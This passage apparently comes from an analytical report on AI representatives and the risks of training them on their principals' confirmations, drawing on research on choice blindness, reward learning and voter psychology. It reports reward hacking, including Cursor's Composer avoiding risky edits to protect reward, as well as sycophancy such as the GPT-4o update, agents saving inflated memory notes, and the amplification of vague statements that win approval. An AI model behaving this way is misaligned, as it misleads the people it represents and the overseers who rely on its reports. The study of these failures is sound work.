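Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped text in this way. Another 34.5% still matched the response the participant had originally chosen, and 35.5% were general enough to apply to either. Language models did most of this sorting, although Wu checked their classifications by hand.

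These results don't show that a principal would miss 91% of a representative's errors, because participants were choosing between unfamiliar texts written by an AI, often on subjects that meant nothing to them. They may have had only a slight preference to begin with. People detect more changes to their own moral and political attitudes, from 22% for the Swedish policy answers to 48.6% for current moral issues. A parent's opinion on a social media ban is more like these attitudes than like a choice between two chatbot answers. A long statement full of arguments the parent has never used would be closer to Wu's task.

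### Noticing without objecting

Researchers seriously dispute whether choice blindness is blindness at all. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer screen, swapped eight choices for each person, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped trials, which they did with few false alarms. Together, the two kinds of report covered 92.1% of the swaps. Participants' pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't reported at the time.

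Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine later said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choices they knew they had not made. In a second experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants never reported about a quarter of the swaps, so some may have gone unnoticed. These results still weaken the claim that people have little access to their own choices.

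They do much less to show that confirmation is evidence of accuracy. If the parent notices that a statement is wrong but confirms it anyway, because objecting feels awkward or they assume the system has its reasons, the committee receives the same false confirmation. Wu makes this point about training data, which records the annotator's choice but not their private doubts. The reason for the false confirmation matters more when choosing a remedy. People who notice an error but keep quiet might speak up if objecting took one click and they knew the developer wanted to hear about mistakes. People who miss the error need something to compare the statement with, such as their own earlier words.

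The table shows how often people pointed out or corrected the changes at the time. The last column gives the largest diagnostic value a confirmation could have if people missed a representative's errors as often as they missed these changes and confirmed every accurate statement.

| What people had judged | Changes they pointed out | Largest possible *D* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of unfamiliar AI texts | 9% | 1.10 | Wu |
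| Pairs of faces on cards | 13% | 1.15 | Johansson and colleagues |
| Party-political policies | 22% | 1.28 | Hall and colleagues, 2013 |
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 1.51 | Hall and colleagues, 2012 |
| Current moral issues | 48.6% | 1.95 | Hall and colleagues, 2012 |
| Pairs of photographs on a screen | 56.4% | 2.29 | Grassi and colleagues |
| Recollections | 61% | 2.56 | *Self-delivered misinformation* |

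If 70% of statements are accurate to begin with, a confirmation would raise the probability that a statement is accurate to only about 72% at the level of Wu's study, and to about 82% at the level for current moral issues. Both are below the 87.5% in the worked example, which assumed that the parent would reject 70% of wrong statements.

These limits could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for an AI representative. The experimenters used a magic trick to make altered answers look like the participants' own, and the participants had no reason to be suspicious. The parent knows that software wrote the statement and that it may be wrong. But the participants had given their real answers only minutes before, while the parent may have spoken to the representative months ago or never have discussed the topic. The experimenters also mostly reversed people's answers outright, whereas a representative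 is more likely to drop a condition or turn a mild view into a strong one, which is harder to spot.

### When nobody objects

All of these people at least looked at the altered answer. On Habermolt, where an opinion counts unless its user steps in, many users may never see what their agent wrote. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one.

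Silence also has a diagnostic value, calculated in the same way. Suppose that users who read an opinion object, like the parent in the worked example, to 70% of inaccurate opinions and 10% of accurate ones, but that they read only one opinion in ten. Then 99% of accurate opinions and 93% of inaccurate opinions go unchallenged. The ratio is about 1.06, so an unchallenged opinion is accurate with probability 0.71, compared with 0.70 before the platform published it. If users read every opinion, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and silence would give the committee as much evidence of accuracy as a confirmation does.

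The low revision rate doesn't show whether the agents make few mistakes or users miss many of them. Seven corrections per hundred opinions could mean that ten were wrong, and that users read all hundred and caught 70% of the errors. It could also mean that fifty were wrong, and that users read only one in five opinions and caught 70% of the errors in those.

The corrections users made give some reason to doubt the reply. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion. Some wanted an absolute claim qualified, so that "always" became "generally". Others wanted the agent to mention a second position alongside the one it had taken. One user, given a passage written in expert prose, wrote "I don't even know what this is saying" and asked for something simpler. That user could easily have left the opinion unchanged without understanding it.

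Three of the 12 cases ended without a correction. In one of them, a user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point about history in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Anyone who measured satisfaction by counting revisions would count this user as satisfied.

But these cases cannot show how common errors are. About half followed an email directing users to opinions the developers had flagged as likely misrepresentations, and people who complain are not typical users. Most of the other opinions may have been fine.

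To settle the matter, the platform would need to record which opinions users open, then check a random sample of the ones nobody revised. It would ask each sampled user the debate's question before showing them the agent's answer, and compare the two. If nearly all the answers matched, the low number of revisions would reflect good representation, but if a third conflicted, users would have been leaving errors in place. The platform would have to include people who ignore its emails, perhaps by paying them to answer, because the users who reply readily are probably the ones who correct their agents. It should also sample mostly recent opinions, so that fewer mismatches come from people who have changed their minds.

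## How confirmations come to act as rewards

The diagnostic value *D* describes what a committee can infer from a confirmation. A representative can also treat a confirmation as evidence and revise its estimate of what the parent thinks. If a confirmation acts as a reward, learning makes the representative produce statements like the one confirmed more often, whatever the approval revealed about the parent.

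Suppose the representative initially puts the chance that the parent opposes the French ban at 50%. It could submit the vague statement about a sensible balance, which the parent would confirm 95% of the time whether they support or oppose the ban. Or it could submit "I oppose a blanket ban", which the parent would confirm 80% of the time if they oppose the ban and 20% of the time if they support it.

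| Statement | Estimated chance that the parent opposes the ban, after a confirmation | The same, after a rejection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Specific | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |

The vague statement earns almost twice as much reward as the specific one, but the parent's response to it leaves the estimate unchanged. Either response to the specific statement is informative. A representative trained to collect confirmations would therefore submit the vague statement, even though the specific one is the better choice for finding out what the parent thinks.

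Confirmations can become rewards in four ways. Developers can train the model's weights on approvals, or train a second model to predict approval and use its predictions as the reward. The agent can write accepted claims into its memory. Developers can also keep whichever prompts and versions win more approval. The evidence on all four comes from chatbots, coding tools and personal assistants, because no published experiment has trained a representative on its principal's confirmations.

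### Why evidence can turn back into reward

Using confirmations as evidence doesn't solve the problem if the representative reads them naively. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that uses its reward to learn what a person values. They describe those values with an unknown utility function *u*, which gives each state of the world *s* a score. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

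*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards *r* and utility functions. *B* is the agent's prediction of the state and the reward, and *C* is its belief about *u* after seeing the reward.

This agent is meant to serve the person's values rather than collect reward, but it assumes that the reward it receives equals the true score of the state. After seeing a reward *r*, its average estimate of *u*(*s*) is therefore *r*. Substituting *r* for that estimate gives *V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *r*, which is the expected reward. If the agent could tamper with its reward sensor, it would have as much reason to do so as an agent that simply maximises reward.

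Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions for which the rewards it predicts match those implied by its beliefs about the person. For example, seeing milk in the fridge should convince you that it is there, but deciding to look inside should not.

Applying this result to AI representatives is an inference, because choosing a vague wording is different from tampering with a sensor. But a representative that counted every confirmation as proof of accuracy would rate itself most highly after submitting statements that nobody rejects. To use a confirmation properly as evidence, the representative has to consider how likely the parent would have been to confirm the statement if it were inaccurate.

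### Training weights on approval

The code editor Cursor shows how a company can use acceptance directly as a reward. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the training follows the formula

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for the state of the code, *a* for the suggestion and *R* for the reward. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest. Each suggestion thus pulls the weights towards making it more probable, in proportion to the reward it earned. The programmer's reasons for accepting it don't appear anywhere in the formula.

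In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show no suggestion when acceptance is unlikely. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

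That is a good result for a code editor, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. A representative with the same reward would learn to say nothing on questions where the parent often objects. Those may be the questions where the parent's views are most unusual and a committee most needs to hear them.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Edits became rarer until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

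Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is easier to catch with real users than with an artificial benchmark, because people trying to get work done notice when a tool stops helping. This argument is reasonable for programming, where bad code eventually fails, but it is weaker for a representative, because the parent may never learn how the committee read the statement.

Similar training is possible for personal assistants. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent's weights while people use it, drawing on their corrections, explicit feedback and repeated requests. The system separates signals about how well the agent did from signals about what it should have done differently. The second kind is more informative but rarer. If the parent replies "you left out the list of harmful services", the representative learns something about the parent's position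 that a bare confirmation would not reveal.

### Which traits spread

The reward need not mention vagueness for training to increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about how training on a reward changes a model's behaviour. They were studying sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but their first two theorems cover any trait one can measure in a response. They use the following quantities:

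- *x* is the prompt and *y* is a response.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* before this training.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for the response.
- *g*(*x*, *y*) measures the trait. In the simplest case it is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the optimisation pressure. A higher β means that training pushes harder for reward and penalises departures from the original model less.

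The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and staying close to the original model is

π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*.

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by *Z*, the average of that factor over the original model's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After training, the average of the trait is therefore E[*g* · e^(β*r*)] / *Z*, where E is the average over the original model's responses to the prompt. Before training it was E[*g*]. Since *Z* is E[e^(β*r*)], subtracting one from the other gives

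change in *g* = ( E[*g* · e^(β*r*)] − E[*g*] · E[e^(β*r*)] ) / *Z* = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The expression in brackets is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. This gives Theorem 1, that a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the responses the model already gives, it covaries positively with the factor that rewards generate.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation. When β is small, e^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r* and *Z* is close to 1, so the change is approximately β · Cov(*g*, *r*). If that covariance is positive on average across prompts, any sufficiently small amount of optimisation makes the trait more common. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change is approximately

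β · *p*(1 − *p*) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where *p* is the share of the original model's responses that have it.

Now let the trait be vagueness. Suppose that 20% of the representative's statements are vague, and that the parent confirms 95% of those and 75% of the specific ones. Taking these confirmation rates as the rewards, the exact formula gives the following shares of vague statements:

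| Optimisation pressure β | Vague statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If the original model never wrote vague statements, *p* would be 0 and this kind of training could not introduce them. Instructions like Habermolt's, which require a clear position in the first sentence, help by keeping *p* low. But if vague statements still win more approval, training will still make them more common.

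The claim that vague statements win more approval is an inference about how principals respond. The theorems don't establish it, and only data on principals could confirm it. Shapira and colleagues tested the corresponding condition for sycophancy. They took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Optimising for approval could likewise make a representative more accurate if its principal reliably preferred accurate statements.

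The mathematics also describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the percentages in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. This is always the case in ratification, because the parent both supplies the opinion and approves the statement. But a representative is supposed to agree with its principal, so the concern applies only when the parent prefers a statement for some reason other than accuracy.

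### Training a model to predict approval

Few users give feedback, so a developer may train a second model to predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this for the company's chatbot. Users can leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a message, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million messages to estimate how likely a message was to receive a heart. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, the model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users left hearts.

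They then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
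| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The farewells illustrate the covariance result. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore made farewells more common, although nobody had intended to reward them. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in one message after another.

The 28% increase raised hearts from 0.10% to about 0.13% of messages, so even a rare signal changed the chatbot's behaviour. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A similar change in a representative would directly reduce its accuracy, because it learns the parent's view through follow-up questions.

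The prediction model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, although users tended to leave hearts on answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was useful mainly for improving tone. They considered the middle version a healthy balance because it gained hearts with little loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness was scored by a model trained on annotators' preferences, so the table can't show how many answers became less accurate.

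### Keeping the version that users like

A developer can also reward approval without training on it, by comparing versions and keeping the one that users approve of more often. Suppose the developer of the parent's representative tries two prompts, one asking for a clear position and the other for balanced wording. If principals confirm 75% of the statements from the first and 95% from the second, and the developer keeps the second for that reason, the developer has selected the vaguer policy because it won more approval.

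OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, involved both training and selection. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. The new version flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

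Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed. It shows more clearly how approval affected the choice of which version to release, since OpenAI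 gave trial users' approval more weight than testers' doubts and released the more sycophantic version to everyone.

Han and colleagues at Meta suggest that the company could use their prediction model in a similar way, to block any new version that would lower the rate of hearts. They add that the company should also check helpfulness, factuality and safety, because predicted hearts mostly capture a positive tone.

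### Writing accepted claims into memory

Approval can also influence an agent's later statements through its memory. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that looks for keywords in the user's next message and turns them into a reward between −1 and 1. A reward higher than usual moves a numerical profile of the user towards the memories the agent has just used, and a reward lower than usual moves it away from them. If the parent replied "great" to the vague statement, the notes that produced it would gain influence over later statements.

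An agent with memory can use feedback as evidence about the user rather than as a reward. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes agents that ask the user about ambiguous requests before acting and use corrections afterwards to fix mistaken beliefs about the user. In simulated shopping and robotics tasks, using both kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone.

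Even without a numerical reward, an agent can base later answers on a claim it has accepted. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called PASB. Each of its 1,600 tasks starts with a chat in which a user makes a dubious claim. The researchers then delete the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new chat, so the agent can carry the claim forward only in notes it chose to write. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything instead. The agent noted this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

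Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, follow-up answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Mao and colleagues call this rate downstream failure, and it averages four measures, such as whether an answer sides with the claim or treats it as fact. The agents decided what to save, so some of the gap may reflect claims they were inclined to accept anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

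Newer models failed much less often. With one framework, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Saving a claim still raised the failure rate, from 16.8% to 40.8% for the newest models in four families.

PASB studies claims that users made and agents accepted. The roles are reversed in a confirmed stance statement, which the agent makes and the user accepts. Failure also differs, because an assistant that repeats a user's mistaken belief as fact has failed, while a representative that reports the same belief as its principal's view has done its job.

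The changes agents made while writing their notes are more relevant to representatives. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user gave it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference or a rule. In 25.0%, the note omitted that the claim came from the user or that the user was uncertain about it. The framing of a claim also affected whether agents saved it. Agents using one framework saved 23% of claims that users offered as opinions and 74% of those that users presented as notes they had written. A confirmed statement looks more like a note than a passing remark, so a representative might save it readily and treat it as settled.

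Mao and colleagues tested four mitigations on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives downstream failure before and after each.

| Mitigation | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
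| A strong instruction tells the agent not to save the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

The figures for the three corrections cover only follow-up questions in the same domain as the claim. Correcting the note worked better than retracting the claim in conversation, which suggests that a parent who spots a mistake should be able to edit the memory as well as the statement. Treating every note as unverified worked best of the three, but a representative that doubted all its notes would have little to base its statements on.

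The instruction against saving seems to have done more than reduce the number of notes. With Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and failure fell by 6 points. Judging by the difference in failure between this model's runs with and without a saved claim, the drop in saved claims would account for only about 2 of those points. The instruction may also have made the agent more sceptical of the claim itself. A weaker warning lowered failure by only about 2 points.

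### What gets lost in the notes

A memory system can also distort a conversation by keeping only part of it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with a benchmark called MIST. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a related question that it had answered correctly without any context. When GPT-5.2 could read the whole conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of moral questions. When it saw only the notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it switched on 41.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

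The notes tended to keep the user's claim and leave out the assistant's objections. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, so the system recorded a change of mind if the user stated it. Accurate notes influenced models just as much, and often led them to fix answers they had first got wrong.

Bensal and colleagues roughly halved the rate on moral questions by having Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's. But the resulting notes often recorded the assistant's objections as part of the user's own beliefs. That may be acceptable in an assistant answering factual questions, but a representative that did this would be misreporting the user's beliefs. Bensal and colleagues got a better result by replacing the notes with a summary that tracked who had said what, which cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

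Real conversations show a related effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked several models for advice on situations where an online community had judged the asker to be in the wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

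For the three models that changed, the full conversations had much smaller effects than the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They also asked participants whether explanations of political topics reflected their views. Explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. A representative needs to mirror views in this way, without the extra validation that came with the profiles.

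### Does fixing the weights prevent the problem?

A representative with fixed weights can still learn to win confirmation, because its policy also depends on the prompt, the notes and how the system chooses among drafts. Fixed weights do, though, rule out one kind of learning and make the system's behaviour easier to test.

Suppose the representative writes several drafts of a statement and submits the one with the highest predicted approval. If 20% of its drafts are vague, and the predictor always scores those above the specific ones, it submits a vague statement whenever at least one draft is vague. This happens 59% of the time with four drafts and 89% with ten. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of their covariance result for this kind of selection, which works without changing the weights. A developer who replaces the prompt every month with whichever version wins more confirmations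 can also move the representative towards vague statements without changing the model.

The objection holds if the weights are fixed and approval does not affect the notes, the prompt, the choice of drafts or the choice of version. In that case, confirmations cannot make the representative vaguer over time. It may still be vague from the start, because developers often train the underlying model on people's preferences before anyone uses it as a representative.

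## Why vague and incomplete statements are easy to approve

The covariance result implies that training on confirmations makes a representative vaguer only if principals approve vague statements more often than specific ones. The examples so far have assumed that they do. No experiment has measured this for AI representatives, but there is related evidence from personality tests, election campaigns and AI systems that write policy for groups.

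### Measuring vagueness

The more decisions a statement fits, the vaguer it is. Suppose the committee can choose between the full ban, the Senate's narrower version and no new law. "I support a ban on all social media for under-15s" fits only the full ban. "I oppose a blanket ban" fits the other two options. "Any new rules should strike a sensible balance" fits all three, because even a parent who wants no new law can agree with it. How vague a statement is depends on the options, so one that settles this committee's question may be useless to a later committee deciding which services go on the list.

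Counting decisions doesn't show how far a confirmed statement distinguishes the parent from other people. For that, let *q* be the share of people who would confirm the same statement about themselves. The information in a confirmation, measured in bits, is

*I* = −log₂ *q*.

Each bit halves the group of people the parent might belong to.

| Share who would confirm the statement | Information | Parents left, out of 1,000 |
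|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 950 |
| 70% | 0.5 bits | 700 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 500 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 100 |

A statement can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. "Platforms should remove child abuse images within a day" fits only one decision about a deadline, but nearly everyone would sign it. Very few parents could say "I keep bees," but it has no bearing on the ban. A useful statement rules out some of the committee's options, and many other people would refuse to sign it.

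Neither measure captures accuracy, since a specific statement can be wrong. But *q* accounts for careless approval. If people in a hurry confirm everything, *q* is close to 1 for every statement and the information is close to zero.

If a representative knows nothing about its principal, the chance of a confirmation is *q*, the share of people who would sign the statement, so the statements most likely to be confirmed are the least informative. A representative with good notes might submit a statement that only 10% of people would sign and still have a 90% chance that its principal confirms it. A representative therefore gains the most from being vague when its notes contain little about its principal.

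### Descriptions that fit everyone

A handwriting reader in a nightclub told the psychologist Bertram Forer that the method was scientific because clients agreed with the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a classroom experiment that supports his claim.

Thirty-nine students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and other interests. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical and contained 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

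The students also judged each statement separately, so one can estimate how much information each carried.

| Statement | Students who marked it true | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical | 38 of 39 | 0.04 bits |
| Has security as a major goal in life | 28 of 39 | 0.5 bits |
| Has had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 of 39 | 1.1 bits |
| Has some rather unrealistic aspirations | 12 of 39 | 1.7 bits |

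The two statements that the fewest students accepted were also among the least flattering, so the results can't separate the effect of vagueness from that of flattery. No student received a genuine sketch, so we also don't know whether the class would have rated an accurate, specific description lower.

Forer's explanation was that almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree. People differ in the strength and relative importance of each trait. A description that leaves out those differences is true of almost everyone, so asking someone to confirm it is a useless test. The same is true of many political opinions. Nearly all parents value both their children's safety and their children's freedom, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, which the vague statement about a sensible balance leaves out.

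The students were also less critical in their overall ratings than in their answers on single statements. Some gave the sketch a perfect score after accepting only 8 of its 13 statements. The most critical student accepted five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the questionnaire behind it a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of individual statements. A parent would probably catch more problems by confirming a stance statement sentence by sentence than by approving the whole paragraph at once.

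Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The term covers descriptions that seem to fit because they are trivial, and trivial descriptions in which the writer has hidden a substantive claim that may be wrong. A representative might write, "Children deserve to be safe online, families matter, and the law should step in where parents cannot." The parent agrees with the first two clauses and overlooks the third, which a committee could take as support for the full ban. The committee would then be misled by a statement the parent had approved, whereas a purely vague statement would only have been uninformative.

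Researchers have replicated Forer's result many times, and some recent work concerns AI. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read forecasts of how they would invest in future. They were told that the forecasts came from an AI system, from astrology and from a personality test. In fact, the researchers had written the forecasts in advance and randomly chose whether each person saw favourable or unfavourable ones. People rated the favourable forecasts 36% more valid and 42% more personalised. None of the forecasts was based on the person reading it, so a better fit can't explain the difference. However, people can't immediately check a forecast of their own future behaviour, whereas a parent can compare a stance statement with what they already think.

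*Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use chatbots to tell their fortunes, based on more than 23,000 posts and comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and interviews with 32 users and professional diviners. Users often called a reading accurate because it matched details of their lives. Some tested the chatbot by repeating a question or comparing several models, which is a better check than asking whether one answer feels right. Earlier reports cited in the paper describe others who kept adding context until they got the answer they wanted. A parent who asks for rewrites until the statement sounds good may be doing the same.

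### Why voters accept vague candidates

Politicians also need approval from people who disagree with one another. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle treated a vague candidate as a lottery in which voters know the chances of each policy but not which one they will get.

Suppose a voter who wants the full ban values it at 1, no new law at 0 and the Senate's compromise at *m*. One candidate promises the compromise. The other promises only a sensible balance, which the voter takes as an even chance of the full ban or no law, worth 0.5. The voter prefers the vague candidate if *m* is below 0.5, that is, if the compromise is closer in value to no law than to the full ban. A voter who wants no law can reason the same way, so a vague candidate can beat a moderate one if enough voters prefer the gamble to the compromise. If most voters dislike risk, the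 moderate wins.

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, 2009) used experiments in a national survey of Americans to test how voters react to vague candidates. Vagueness did not put voters off overall and sometimes attracted them. Without party labels, the voters who responded well to vagueness tended to be comfortable with risk or unsure of their own policy preferences. Party labels made vagueness more attractive. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party held views close to theirs, but they did not assume the worst about one from the other party.

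A representative is like a candidate from the voter's own party, because the parent expects it to be on their side and may read "a sensible balance" as the balance they would strike themselves. A representative may lose even less support by being vague than a candidate does, because a parent who is asked only whether a sentence describes them may not think about how the committee will use it, whereas a voter has to live with whatever the candidate does in office. If Shepsle's argument carries over, parents should be more likely to object to vague statements when they have a firm view, dislike risk and can see which decisions the committee might base on the statement.

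### Group statements on Habermolt

Habermolt's agents also write statements for whole groups, and its developers have compared methods for writing them. Low and Duys worried that a process aimed at agreement would favour bland statements that nobody objects to. Low and colleagues took the opinions from ten deliberations and used ten methods to produce one group statement for each. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results.

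To measure representativeness, a judge read an agent's notes and opinion and compared the method's statement with a baseline statement that a language model had written from all the opinions in a single step. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and only consistent verdicts counted. The score is the share of these verdicts that the method won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

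The judges scored actionability from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle scores 1, and a direction without specifics scores 2. A score of 4 requires a named actor, a specific action and at least one binding detail, such as a deadline. A statement that scores 5 reads like legislation. The table shows six of the ten methods, with GPT's score first and Claude's second.

| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
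|---|---|---|
| Deployed method: agents propose and rank statements | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different way of counting them | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| Baseline: one model writes the statement | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model, told to find the strongest position | 0.42, 0.71 | 1.7, 1.1 |
| The most disagreeable of the agents' proposals | 0.13, 0.11 | 1.9, 1.2 |

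The remaining four methods all lost to the baseline on representativeness under both judges.

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline takes a position some agents won't endorse. Both judges, GPT and Claude, agreed that asking for specificity produced more specific statements, but they disagreed sharply about the size of the trade-off. When GPT judged, the specific statements lost about three-quarters of their comparisons with the baseline. When Claude judged, they won 87% and came close to the deployed method. No principals rated the statements, so nobody knows which judge is closer to what the principals would have said.

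The platform's instructions already tell agents to propose specific, actionable statements and to rank vague ones low. Even so, the winning statements scored 2.2 and 1.5, at or below the level of a direction without specifics. Telling a system to be clear may not be enough if it then selects whatever is widely acceptable. Controversial statements can also be vague. The prompt for the strongest position produced the least actionable statements of all ten methods, according to both judges.

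A group statement has to satisfy many agents, but a stance statement needs only one person's approval, so an individual's representative should have less incentive to be vague. These results can't show how strong that incentive would be.

The opinions that Habermolt's agents write for individuals have a different weakness. They usually take a side, but the similarity scores showed that agents working from memory often write much the same opinion for different people. The 107 opinions from agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747, against 0.745), so the sameness is probably not a quirk of one model. If most principals would confirm such an opinion, each confirmation provides little information, however firm the opinion sounds. Interviewing people about the topic seems to help, but it takes time that the representative was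 supposed to save.

### From prose to budgets

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran into the problem of easy agreement while developing their AI representatives, which they call pluralistic agents. They first tested the agents on personas, simulated people played by language models. In 1,000 discussions, groups of agents wrote rules for AI swarms, large teams of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed.

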